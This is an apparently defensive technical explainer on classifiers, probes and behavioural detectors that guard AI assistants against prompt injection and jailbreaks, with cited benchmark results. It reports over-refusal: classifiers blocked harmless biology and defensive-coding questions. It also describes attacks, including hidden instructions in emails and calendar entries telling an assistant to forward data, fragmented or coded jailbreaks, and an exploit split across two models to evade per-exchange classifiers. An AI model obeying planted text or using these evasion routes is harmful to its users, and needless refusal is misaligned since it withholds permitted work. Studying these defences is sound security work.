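Small classifiers can take only short inputs. Meta's two open Prompt Guard 2 detectors accept 512 tokens at a time. The model card for the larger one, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel. The newsletter becomes two segments of 512 tokens and one of 176, with the hidden sentence in the second segment.

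The classifier is usually an encoder. A chat model reads each token in the light of those before it, whereas an encoder also uses the tokens that come after. It condenses the segment into a list of numbers, from which a final layer calculates a raw score *m* for "malicious" and another, *b*, for "benign". A standard formula turns these into a probability:

p(malicious) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *m*))

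If the raw scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. If *m* is 2 and *b* is −1, it is about 0.95.

If the newsletter's three segments score 0.02, 0.95 and 0.01, the software should use the highest score for the whole text. Averaging would hide the attack, because the two harmless segments lower the score to 0.33.

A segment boundary can also split an instruction into two pieces that look less suspicious than the whole. Sheltron, the developer of a 2026 detector for agents, reduces this risk with overlapping windows. Each window has 1,024 tokens and starts 768 tokens after the previous one starts, so an instruction of up to about 250 tokens always appears whole in at least one window.

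In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Zhuowen Liu (2026) ran fifteen detectors according to their documentation, and most of them cut off inputs that were too long. A detector that stopped after 512 tokens would not have read the newsletter's hidden sentence.

The software then compares the score with a threshold, often 0.5, and passes, logs or blocks the text. *RAISED* (2026) describes an agent that runs Prompt Guard 2 on every new tool output. If the classifier flags an output, the software replaces all of it with a notice that data was omitted because of a prompt injection. The agent can keep working, but the user loses the genuine part of the newsletter. Other applications stop the task and ask a person what to do.

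### What the classifier learns from

Developers usually start with an encoder, such as Microsoft's DeBERTa, already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. They then train it further on texts labelled as attacks or harmless, adjusting the model to make the correct label more probable.

Meta took its harmless examples from public collections of web text, user prompts and instructions to language models. The attack examples came from public collections of jailbreaks and injections, synthetic examples Meta generated, and testers' attempts to fool earlier versions of Prompt Guard.

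In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) described the training data for their open detector in more detail. They combined 20 public datasets and found few examples in some formats that attackers often use, such as spreadsheet files, so they had GPT-4o-mini write injections in 17 formats, including emails, web pages and log files. The final set had 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 attacks, only 435 of which GPT-4o-mini wrote in this step. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the final version of the paper as *PIGuard*, the detector's new name.

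Developers also have to decide what counts as an attack. The first Prompt Guard had a separate label for text that might make a model follow instructions by accident, but Meta dropped it because the category was too broad to be useful. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) explain in *LlamaFirewall* that the classifier had no information about what the user wanted or what the application was for, so it flagged too much harmless text. Prompt Guard 2 labels a text malicious only if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, regardless of whether the text is harmful or the attempt is likely to work.

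The newsletter's hidden sentence meets this definition because it tells the assistant to disregard the user, but a polite request for the invoices that didn't mention earlier instructions would not. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier by resembling ordinary business instructions, and Meta now excludes most attacks of that kind from its own classifier's scope. This should make Meta's classifier less likely to block emails like Daniel's, which asked a colleague to reply about a team event. LlamaFirewall, Meta's security toolkit for agents, pairs Prompt Guard 2 with a separate check that compares the agent's actions with the user's request.

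### What moving the threshold does

The invented figures below show what an operator might gain and lose by raising the threshold. The last column assumes that false alarms are independent.

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Harmless emails flagged | Chance of a false alarm in 20 harmless emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 3% | 46% |
| 0.9 | 85% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.99 | 60% | 0.1% | 2% |

An agent may read dozens of tool outputs in one task, so even a false-positive rate of 1% can interrupt a large share of its tasks. Developers therefore often report how many attacks a detector catches at a fixed low false-positive rate.

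A detector with a high AUC can still miss most attacks when its false-positive rate is kept low. Meta tested its own detectors on a private set of English jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 but caught only 21.2% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model had an AUC of 0.998 and caught 97.5% at the same false-positive rate.

Two such different detection rates can occur with similar AUCs because the AUC covers every threshold. Suppose 2% of harmless texts score higher than nearly all attacks. The AUC can still be about 0.98, since a randomly chosen attack outscores the other 98% of harmless texts. But to flag only 1% of harmless texts, the operator has to set the threshold above the scores of nearly all attacks, and so misses those attacks.

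Meta attributes the improvement to a new training penalty for excessive confidence on harmless texts. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for becoming ever more certain about its examples, which can make it unreliable on text unlike them. Meta says that prompts similar to known attacks now reliably get the highest scores, even when the test data differ from the training data.

The threshold can also depend on how much useful work the agent loses. Chennabasappa and colleagues tested this with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks while some tool outputs contain injections. They replayed recorded runs from ten models and ran the detector on the messages in order. They counted a task as failed if the detector flagged anything in a successful harmless run, and an attack as prevented if it flagged anything in a successful attack.

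The larger Prompt Guard 2 model reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%, preventing 57% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The share of tasks completed fell from 47.7% to 47.0%, a relative loss of 1.5%. Meta also reports that the same detector prevented 81.2% of attacks at a threshold that reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%.

All the injections in the replayed runs followed one template, which presents the attacker's request as an important message. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that this is a narrow class of attack and that Prompt Guard 2 alone may not be enough against a wider range of attacks.

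### Microsoft's Prompt Shields

Microsoft's Prompt Shields has separate screens for user prompts and for documents, such as emails and web pages. The user-prompt screen, formerly called Jailbreak risk detection, looks for the families of jailbreak described earlier. The document screen looks for instructions that a third party has planted.

One of Microsoft's examples of an attack is a document that tells the assistant to announce on a company's blog that the company's security has been breached. An employee might legitimately ask for the same post. Most user messages are commands, so a filter for user prompts can't treat a command as suspicious in itself. Commands addressed to the assistant are much less common in documents.

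Microsoft sorts document attacks into ten classes, six of which describe what the attacker wants. The examples in the table are not Microsoft's, and several come from incidents and tests described earlier.

| Class | What the commands try to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated content | Falsify, hide or promote information | Make a summary of a news article very negative |
| Access to systems | Create a back door or gain extra privileges | Add an administrator account |
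| Information gathering | Steal, change or delete data | Put sensitive text from internal files in an image's address |
| Availability | Make the assistant unusable or wrong | Return random numbers instead of a summary |
| Fraud | Obtain money or passwords, or act without permission | Buy a fake software licence |
| Malware | Spread malicious software | Email a malicious link to the user's contacts |

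The other four classes are techniques, the same four that Microsoft lists for user attacks: attempts to change the rules, invented conversation turns, role-play and encoding.

The document screen can run on tool responses and on the user's input, because some applications send a document with the user's message. The email assistant fetches the newsletter with a tool, so a developer who turned on document scanning only for user input would miss the hidden sentence.

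Each result contains two true-or-false values, "detected" and "filtered". If the developer chose to block attacks, a flagged newsletter is both detected and filtered. If the developer chose to annotate them, it is detected but not filtered, and the model still receives it. The application can then record the event, warn the user or restrict what the agent may do next, but annotation does not protect against attacks if the application ignores the result. When Prompt Shields seems to miss attacks, Microsoft tells developers to compare the two values and check that the protection is assigned to the right model or agent and turned on at the right points.

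Developers can choose a different action for each screen. Microsoft's sample code annotates attacks in user prompts and blocks those in documents. This may suit an assistant whose users often ask unusual questions but rarely need it to follow instructions in a document.

The result doesn't include a score, so a developer who gets too many false alarms can't use it to set a stricter threshold. Microsoft suggests switching from blocking to annotation, reviewing which classes cause the false alarms, and exempting trusted sources from document scanning. Exempting a source is risky if it also carries other people's text, as GitHub's MCP server does.

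The document screen also has an optional feature called Spotlighting, which marks documents as less trustworthy for the main model instead of looking for attacks. Microsoft's guide doesn't give the size, training data or error rates of the Prompt Shields classifier, while developers of open detectors publish more of this information.

### Three open detectors compared

Detectors from 2024 and 2025 were trained mostly on prompts typed into chatbots and on general collections of attacks. Some newer ones, including one that Horizon-Labs released in 2026, are trained on the kind of text that agents receive.

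| | Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | PIGuard | Horizon-Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 279 million | 184 million | 308 million |
| Maximum input | 512 tokens, with longer text split | 512 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Harmless training text | Web text, prompts and instructions | 61,089 texts, mostly from public datasets | Public datasets |
| Attacks in training | Public, synthetic and from Meta's testers | 15,666, mostly from public datasets | Public, including injections planted in documents and tool responses |

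Meta calls the larger Prompt Guard 2 model "86M", though Zhuowen Liu lists it at 279 million parameters. The first version uses the same multilingual base model, and its model card, Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, lists 86 million parameters in the main part of the network and another 192 million that store a vector for each token in the vocabulary.

The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model takes 19.3 milliseconds to score 512 tokens on a data-centre GPU, compared with 92.4 milliseconds for the larger one. On Meta's private English test set, the smaller model caught 88.7% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. On a version of the test set that Meta machine-translated into other languages, its AUC was 0.942, compared with 0.995 for the larger model. The smaller model's base model was not trained on multilingual text.

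Horizon-Labs published the script that assembles its training data, and says it removed its evaluation texts from that data. Liu searched the five datasets of injections planted in documents and tool responses for attacks from the three benchmarks used to compare fifteen detectors, and found no copies. Horizon-Labs's detector still caught the most injections on both agent benchmarks. Liu attributes this to the form of the detector's training texts, which resemble the structured tool outputs an agent receives.

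Before each text it classifies, Sheltron inserts special tokens that give the text's role, its source and how far to trust it. An attacker could try to forge these labels by writing the same tokens in an email, so Sheltron replaces any that appear in the text itself. The classifier has only 68 million parameters. Besides the main score, it estimates the attacker's aim and technique, such as stealing data by impersonating an authority.

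Sheltron reports an F1 score of 0.990 on its internal test set and 0.962 on a mixture of unnamed public datasets. It also warns developers to keep enforcing permissions when the agent acts, because the classifier only provides a signal.

None of these detectors can read instructions in an image, but *WARD*, a family of detectors for agents that browse the web, checks both a page's HTML and its appearance on screen. Its developers built a dataset of about 177,000 samples to train it.

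### Over-defence

A programmer might ask a chatbot whether it's safe to ignore a warning in their code. Li and Liu found that ProtectAI v2, then one of the best open detectors, labelled such a question an injection. They examined the detector's attention weights, which indicate how much each word influences the result, and found that the word "ignore" dominated them.

Li and Liu use "over-defence" to mean a classifier's tendency to flag harmless text because it contains words common in attacks. If "ignore" appears in many training attacks but few harmless texts, a classifier can score well in training by relying on that word, without learning the difference between ignoring a compiler warning and ignoring a developer's instructions.

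They built a test set called NotInject to measure the problem. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless texts, then looked for words that ranked much higher in the attacks. For example, a word that ranked 50th in attacks and 4,000th in harmless texts would be a strong candidate. GPT-4o-mini removed irrelevant words, and three people with security expertise scored the rest. This left 113 trigger words.

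GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless texts, so any text a classifier flags is a false alarm. A third of the texts contain one trigger word, a third contain two and a third contain three. They cover everyday questions, technical subjects, fiction and several languages. Li and Liu used GPT-4o-mini to check the texts for accidental injections and then reviewed them by hand.

The paper compared detectors on NotInject, on other harmless texts from the PINT and WildGuard benchmarks, and on attacks from PINT and BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections.

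| Detector | NotInject texts passed | Other harmless texts passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge each text | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

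The first Prompt Guard flagged 336 of the 339 NotInject texts. Llama Guard 3 flagged only one, but it also missed most of the attacks, so a good NotInject score alone doesn't show that a classifier works well. GPT-4o had the best overall balance, but it took almost eight seconds per text, compared with 15 milliseconds for PIGuard. GPT-4o's delay would be hard to tolerate in an application that checks every tool output.

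Meta got very different results for two of these detectors on AgentDojo. With thresholds set so that agents lost 3% of their usefulness, the first Prompt Guard prevented 67.6% of attacks, and ProtectAI's detector prevented 22.2%. Li and Liu scored each detector's yes-or-no decisions, whereas Meta first adjusted every threshold. A detector that flags nearly everything at its usual threshold may therefore work much better at a higher one, though the two tests also used different texts.

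Li and Liu reduced over-defence in PIGuard by finding the words that triggered it. After ordinary training, they gave the classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They then used GPT-4o-mini to write 1,000 harmless texts containing random combinations of the flagged tokens, added these texts to the training data, and trained a new classifier from scratch.

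When trained on the public datasets alone, the classifier caught 70.2% of attacks and passed 75.2% of NotInject texts. Adding the 435 attacks in varied formats raised detection to 76.0% but made over-defence worse, reducing the share of NotInject texts passed to 64.3%. Adding the 1,000 harmless texts then raised that share to 87.3% and detection to 77.4%. Training the existing classifier a little further on the new texts, instead of starting again, raised the NotInject share to only 68.1%, apparently because the first classifier's reliance on trigger words was hard to undo.

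They also tried an existing method that discourages classifiers from relying on such shortcuts. It scored almost as well on NotInject, at 86.7%, but detection fell to 65.5%. Suspicious words are evidence of an attack, so a classifier that gives them too little weight misses more attacks.

PIGuard's 1,000 extra training texts closely resemble NotInject, although it wasn't trained on NotInject itself. The same model wrote both sets, using the same combinations of one, two or three suspicious words. The improvement may therefore be smaller on text that people write. Li and Liu also warn that NotInject may underestimate over-defence in specialised fields such as healthcare and finance. PIGuard still flagged about one in seven of the other harmless texts, which would be far too many for an assistant that reads a busy inbox.

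## Classifiers that read the whole exchange or the model's internal activations

Some prompts look harmless until the model answers them. A user can break a forbidden question into fragments, scatter them through a long piece of code, and ask the model to reassemble the question and answer it. An input classifier receives only the fragments, because the complete question first appears in the model's output.

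Checking only the answer can also fail. If the user has told the model to call laboratory chemicals "food flavourings", the answer may read like cooking advice unless it is read together with the question. Anthropic found both weaknesses in a system it had introduced a year earlier.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They began with a constitution, a list of allowed and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, allowed content includes explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medicines, while forbidden content includes methods for purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed categories help stop the classifiers from treating all chemistry as suspect.

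A language model without safety training then wrote questions in each category, along with harmless and harmful answers. Software translated and paraphrased these examples and wrapped them in known jailbreak techniques, while another automated process generated new attacks. Developers can cover a new threat by editing the list and generating new training data.

The researchers trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier checks the prompt. After every token of the answer, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the model if the score crosses a threshold. Users can still watch the answer appear as the model writes it. The input classifier also learned to block requests for coded answers that the output classifier couldn't interpret without the prompt.

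Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. To win up to $15,000, they had to find a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. Participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports, but none contained a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. One had appeared to, but a software fault had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

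On a sample of prompts from this contest, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with safety training alone. The input classifier alone cut this to 2%, and both classifiers together cut it to 0.5%. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the company couldn't have released it.

A later version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed content. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version reduced the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while raising refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Participants in a bug bounty eventually found one universal jailbreak against this first generation of classifiers.

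### Judging the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scattered fragments and coded answers that got past the separate classifiers also made the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The loss varied so much that attackers could probably find a disguise that weakens the model less.

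Their first remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the answer in the context of the question. It checks the prompt alone before the model starts answering, then checks each new batch of tokens together with everything before it. Its input therefore includes both the fragments of a scattered question and the version the model reassembles, as well as the instruction that defined what "food flavourings" meant.

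The researchers ran their standard input classifier, built on the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, on the whole exchange, which required no new training method. This classifier was larger than the output classifier it replaced, so the system cost 50% more to run.

### What a two-stage system costs

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a classifier that needs a lot of computation on all of them is wasteful. A cascade runs a classifier that needs less computation on every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. A false alarm at the first stage only triggers the second check.

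The average cost per exchange is

C = C₁ + *f* × C₂

where C₁ is the cost of the first stage, C₂ is the cost of the second, and *f* is the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates.

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade used an average of 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433 units, less than half the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The first stage accounted for 77% of that average, so escalating fewer exchanges would have saved little, and the developers needed a first stage that used less compute.

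If the first stage uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, the average falls to 0.055, about an eighth of 0.433. The final system achieved this by reusing calculations the main model had already done.

The researchers measured larger compute savings than the cascade alone would give because they also switched to newer classifiers and made the software more efficient. Their first cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, and the final system used about eight times less again, which gives the total reduction of more than 40-fold that they report. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

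### How a linear probe works

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The model uses them to predict the next token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*z*ₜ = **w** · **a**ₜ + *b*

*p*ₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*ₜ))

Here **a**ₜ contains the activations at token *t*, **w** contains the weights, *b* is a constant, and *p*ₜ is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The second formula turns the raw score *z*ₜ into a probability the same way an input classifier does. Training changes only **w** and *b*, so the main model's answers stay the same.

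A probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, the size of the smallest comparison model, needs about 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many.

A single token can produce a misleadingly high score, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8. The high score alone would give a probability of more than 99.9%, but the average is −3.25, which gives about 4%. If all 16 tokens score 1, the probability is 73%. The smoothed probe responds more to sustained evidence than to a single high-scoring token. In live use, it keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

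### Training a probe to wait for the harm

Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to output a probability of harm at every token. Two conversations might open with the same question about laboratory equipment, with only one going on to weapon instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared opening, though nothing harmful has happened yet.

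To avoid this, the training loss gives more weight to tokens where the probe's smoothed score, written *z̄*ₜ, is high:

L = Σ *q*ₜ × ℓₜ, where *q*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ / τ)

The term ℓₜ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction at token *t*. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

If the smoothed scores at three points are −4, −4 and 3, the last point gets 99.8% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe gets almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless, as long as it detects the harm later. In a harmless exchange, the same high score is an error and accounts for most of the loss. This weighting suits a system that monitors an answer as it appears, because one false alarm is enough to interrupt the user.

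Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks. They set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public chatbot dataset. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing the smoothing or the weighted loss, or using fewer layers, made the probe worse. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did.

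The probe and the Haiku classifier worked better together than either did alone, apparently because they made different mistakes. The researchers used the test data to choose how to weight the two, which inflates the result, but a plain average did almost as well.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a probe could match a separate classifier that was 2% of the main model's size. But the recorded attacks had been written against other defences, and the study warned against relying on them. In a cascade, an attacker who finds a prompt that the weak first stage reliably passes never has to face the stronger one. Only people attacking the complete system could show how serious this weakness was.

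### Red-teaming the complete system

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange. If its score crosses a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too, and the software combines their raw scores:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

For example, if the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined score is −0.25, or a probability of 44%. The probe's score still counts after the escalation, but the classifier's score can outweigh it.

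Testers tried to get four successive systems to answer eight forbidden questions about weapons. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got a system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. The table gives running costs relative to the first system.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative cost | Production traffic refused |
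|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per query as the separate classifiers. Four jailbreaks got the model to answer all eight questions when it was protected by the separate classifiers, and they took an average of 27 hours' work each. Only one did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

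There is weaker evidence that the final system is safer than the two before it. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the previous systems' rate, they would have found one or two in that many queries. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards between campaigns. None of the paid participants found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with automated tools and considerable effort.

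The final system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, in a trial that scored real traffic without affecting users. Cunningham and colleagues report this as an 87% drop from the older design's 0.38% in 2025. But the 0.38% came from 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. Their own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and by that comparison refusals fell by about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two-stage cascade, so the probe's main benefit was that it used less compute.

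### Signs of an injected instruction

These classifiers look for forbidden subjects. An email that tells an assistant to forward invoices contains none, so they would probably let it through. The model's activations may still show that it has started to treat the email's text as an instruction.

The more strongly the role probes that Ye and colleagues trained, described earlier, scored an injected command as the user's words, the more often the command hijacked the model. The application can track which tokens came from an email, so a detector could raise an alarm when the probe scores a run of them as the user's words. It might raise many false alarms, though, because the probes respond to style as well as to labels, and people write emails in much the same style as they write to a chatbot. Daniel's request for a reply about the team event could score as a user's command even if the model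 was not going to act on it.

Task-drift detection compares the model's activations after it has read the user's request with its activations after it has also read the email. A probe examines the difference. An email that only supplies material for a summary should leave the model's representation of its task largely unchanged, while one that gives the model a new task should shift that representation. Because this approach looks for a change of task, it doesn't depend on the attacker using any particular words.

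Both methods need access to the main model's activations. A company that runs an open model can record them, but one that uses a closed model through an API usually has to rely on the provider. A probe also has to be retrained for each new model, because its weights fit only one model's activations.

### Blocking in the 2026 Claude models

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier fired, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user was notified, so a false alarm usually meant a weaker answer rather than no answer. Anthropic reported that the switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% from the earlier trial, because a session can contain many queries and the new classifiers covered far more subjects.

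Biologists were heavily affected because Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch. It couldn't yet separate dangerous research from ordinary work precisely enough. An anonymous tester at seconds0.pages.dev gave Fable 5 a set of 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions, and the classifier blocked 43. It stopped every question on high-school biology and 73% of those on virology, but none on mathematics or philosophy. This was a small test at a single point in time, though the pattern fits Anthropic's account. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

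In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%. People could ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or lab results with far fewer interruptions. Professional biologists benefited much less because questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model.

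Fable 5.1, released in September, uses the probe-and-classifier design for cybersecurity. The probe escalates anything related to cybersecurity, and a separate language model then helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic trained these classifiers mainly on long agent tasks, where it expects the most serious misuse. The classifiers reached the top score on Anthropic's own test of harmful cyber requests.

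According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the new cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. Part of that drop came from a rule change that lets users look for flaws in source code but not write attacks that exploit them. Fable 5.1 still blocked more defensive programming than Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, enforces the same cyber policy as Opus 5, but Anthropic temporarily gave it a wider safety margin while the company works to reduce false positives. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that most cybersecurity tasks go to Opus 4.8 instead.

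Outside testers found it hard to break Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards directly. Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker that got useful information on two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on tasks that required a working exploit, but never got one from Fable 5.1 alone.

In four sessions, Trajectory Labs got an exploit by adding a second, less capable model. Its testers split the work into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as explaining a type of flaw or writing a small utility, without showing Fable 5.1 the overall goal. In three of the four sessions, the second model assembled the exploit from those pieces. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced similar results unaided. But a classifier that examines one exchange at a time can't catch an attack assembled elsewhere.

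### Asking the model to assess its own conversation

A company can also look for misuse after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which software adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

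The model has already processed the conversation and kept the intermediate results in memory, so it only needs to process the new instruction and generate a few more tokens. Unlike a linear probe, this method uses the model's full ability to interpret the conversation, and it should improve as the model does.

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count misuse that both missed. A jailbreak that makes the model treat a request as innocent might also affect its self-assessment.

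That false-positive rate would be high for a system that blocks answers, but here a flag only adds a conversation to a queue that reviewers can sort by priority. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

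## Detecting a hijacked agent from its behaviour

An input classifier scores a text without access to the user's request. A behavioural detector examines what the text makes a model do, so the attack's wording matters less. It may check whether the text distracts a model from a simple test task, or whether the agent's next action serves the user's request. These checks take more compute than a small classifier because they run a large language model, often at every step.

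### Planting a task with a known answer

Suppose an assistant is about to read an email. In a known-answer test, software first gives the email to a separate detection model, preceded by an instruction to repeat a random string, called the key, and ignore the text that follows. The email passes if the key appears in the model's output. Otherwise, the model has probably followed an instruction in the email, so the software flags the email. Because the key is random, an attacker can't simply put it in the email.

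Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, found that this test was unreliable with an ordinary model. Depending on the task, it flagged up to 10% of clean texts and missed up to 21% of injections from one automated attack. Their solution was to train the detection model to be easier to hijack. For a text *x*, let

ℓ(*x*) = −log p(key | test instruction, *x*)

This is small when the model is likely to repeat the key. Training minimises

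L = (average ℓ over clean texts) − (average ℓ over texts with injections)

If a model repeats the key with probability 0.99 after a clean text and 0.001 after an injection, its losses are 0.01 and 6.9, so L is about −6.9. L is zero if the model repeats the key with equal probability in both cases.

The training alternates between attack and defence for three rounds. In each round, a GCG search looks for a string that lets an injection control the application's main model while the detection model still repeats the key. The detection model is then trained not to repeat the key when given those injections, and the next round's search targets the updated model.

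A model that resists injections makes a poor detector. In one test, a hardened model served as both the detector and the main model. As the detector, it missed 99% of the attacks, and 5% of those it missed succeeded against it as the main model. A model may ignore an injected instruction during the detection check but follow it in another context.

Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on seven text tasks, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarisation. Each served as both the genuine task and the injected one, which gave 35,700 texts with injections. In the main tests, DataSentinel flagged at most 1% of clean texts in any task and missed at most 7% of attacks for any pair of tasks. The first version of Prompt Guard flagged 60–100% of the same clean texts.

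A check took about 1.6 seconds, while the main model took 15.3 seconds to do a task. A smaller detection model took 0.7 seconds per check and was almost as accurate.

None of these tests involved an agent with tools. The method also doesn't use the user's request, so it could flag Daniel's harmless email asking a colleague to reply. It detects instructions, so a text that only supplies false information may pass. DataSentinel missed 87% of adaptive attacks when the genuine and injected tasks were both to judge whether a text was positive or negative. In that case, an attack could change the answer without adding an instruction.

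### Running the agent again without the user's request

A hijacked agent's next action depends mainly on the planted text and very little on the user's request. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to detect attacks. Suppose a user asks for a list of tomorrow's meetings, and one meeting's description contains an instruction for AI assistants to email the whole week's schedule to an outside address. An agent that receives the calendar without the user's request has no reason to email anyone unless it follows that instruction. If the agent proposes the same email with and without the request, it is probably following the planted instruction.

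MELON makes this comparison each time the agent proposes tool calls, before they run. It gives a second copy of the agent all the tool outputs so far, but replaces the user's request with a neutral task of summarising the content and carrying out any instructions in it. MELON saves every tool call this copy proposes, because the copy may start on the planted task several steps before the original agent does.

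MELON then turns each tool call into a short description and converts that into a vector that represents its meaning. It compares the vector **c** of a call from the original agent with the vector **h** of each saved call:

similarity = (**c** · **h**) / (|**c**| × |**h**|)

Identical calls score 1, and MELON stops the agent if any pair scores above 0.8. For emails, it compares the recipients and ignores the body, whose wording may differ between the two runs.

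Raising an alarm whenever the second copy proposes a tool call would be simpler, but it would also stop agents that had read a planted instruction and did not follow it.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo's 629 attack cases, using four attack wordings and three models. The most effective wording against GPT-4o succeeded 51.0% of the time without a defence and 0.95% with MELON. When the researchers compared whole responses instead of only tool calls, the rate rose to 17.3%, because the agent wrote different text around the same call in the two runs.

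MELON also reduced the share of tasks GPT-4o completed, from 80.4% to 68.0% without an attack and from 54.1% to 32.9% under the most effective attack. The drop under attack was partly because an alarm ends the whole run. The second run roughly doubles the cost of using a model through an API but adds little delay, because the two runs can happen at the same time.

MELON raised false alarms on nine of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions stored elsewhere, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to real risks, since anyone who can edit the page can direct the agent. But even if the user wrote the list, the agent would still be unable to do what they asked.

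Of 66 attacks that MELON missed, 48 worked through the agent's answer, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive, so there was no tool call to compare. In ten others, the original agent used information it already had while the second copy fetched it again, so their calls didn't match.

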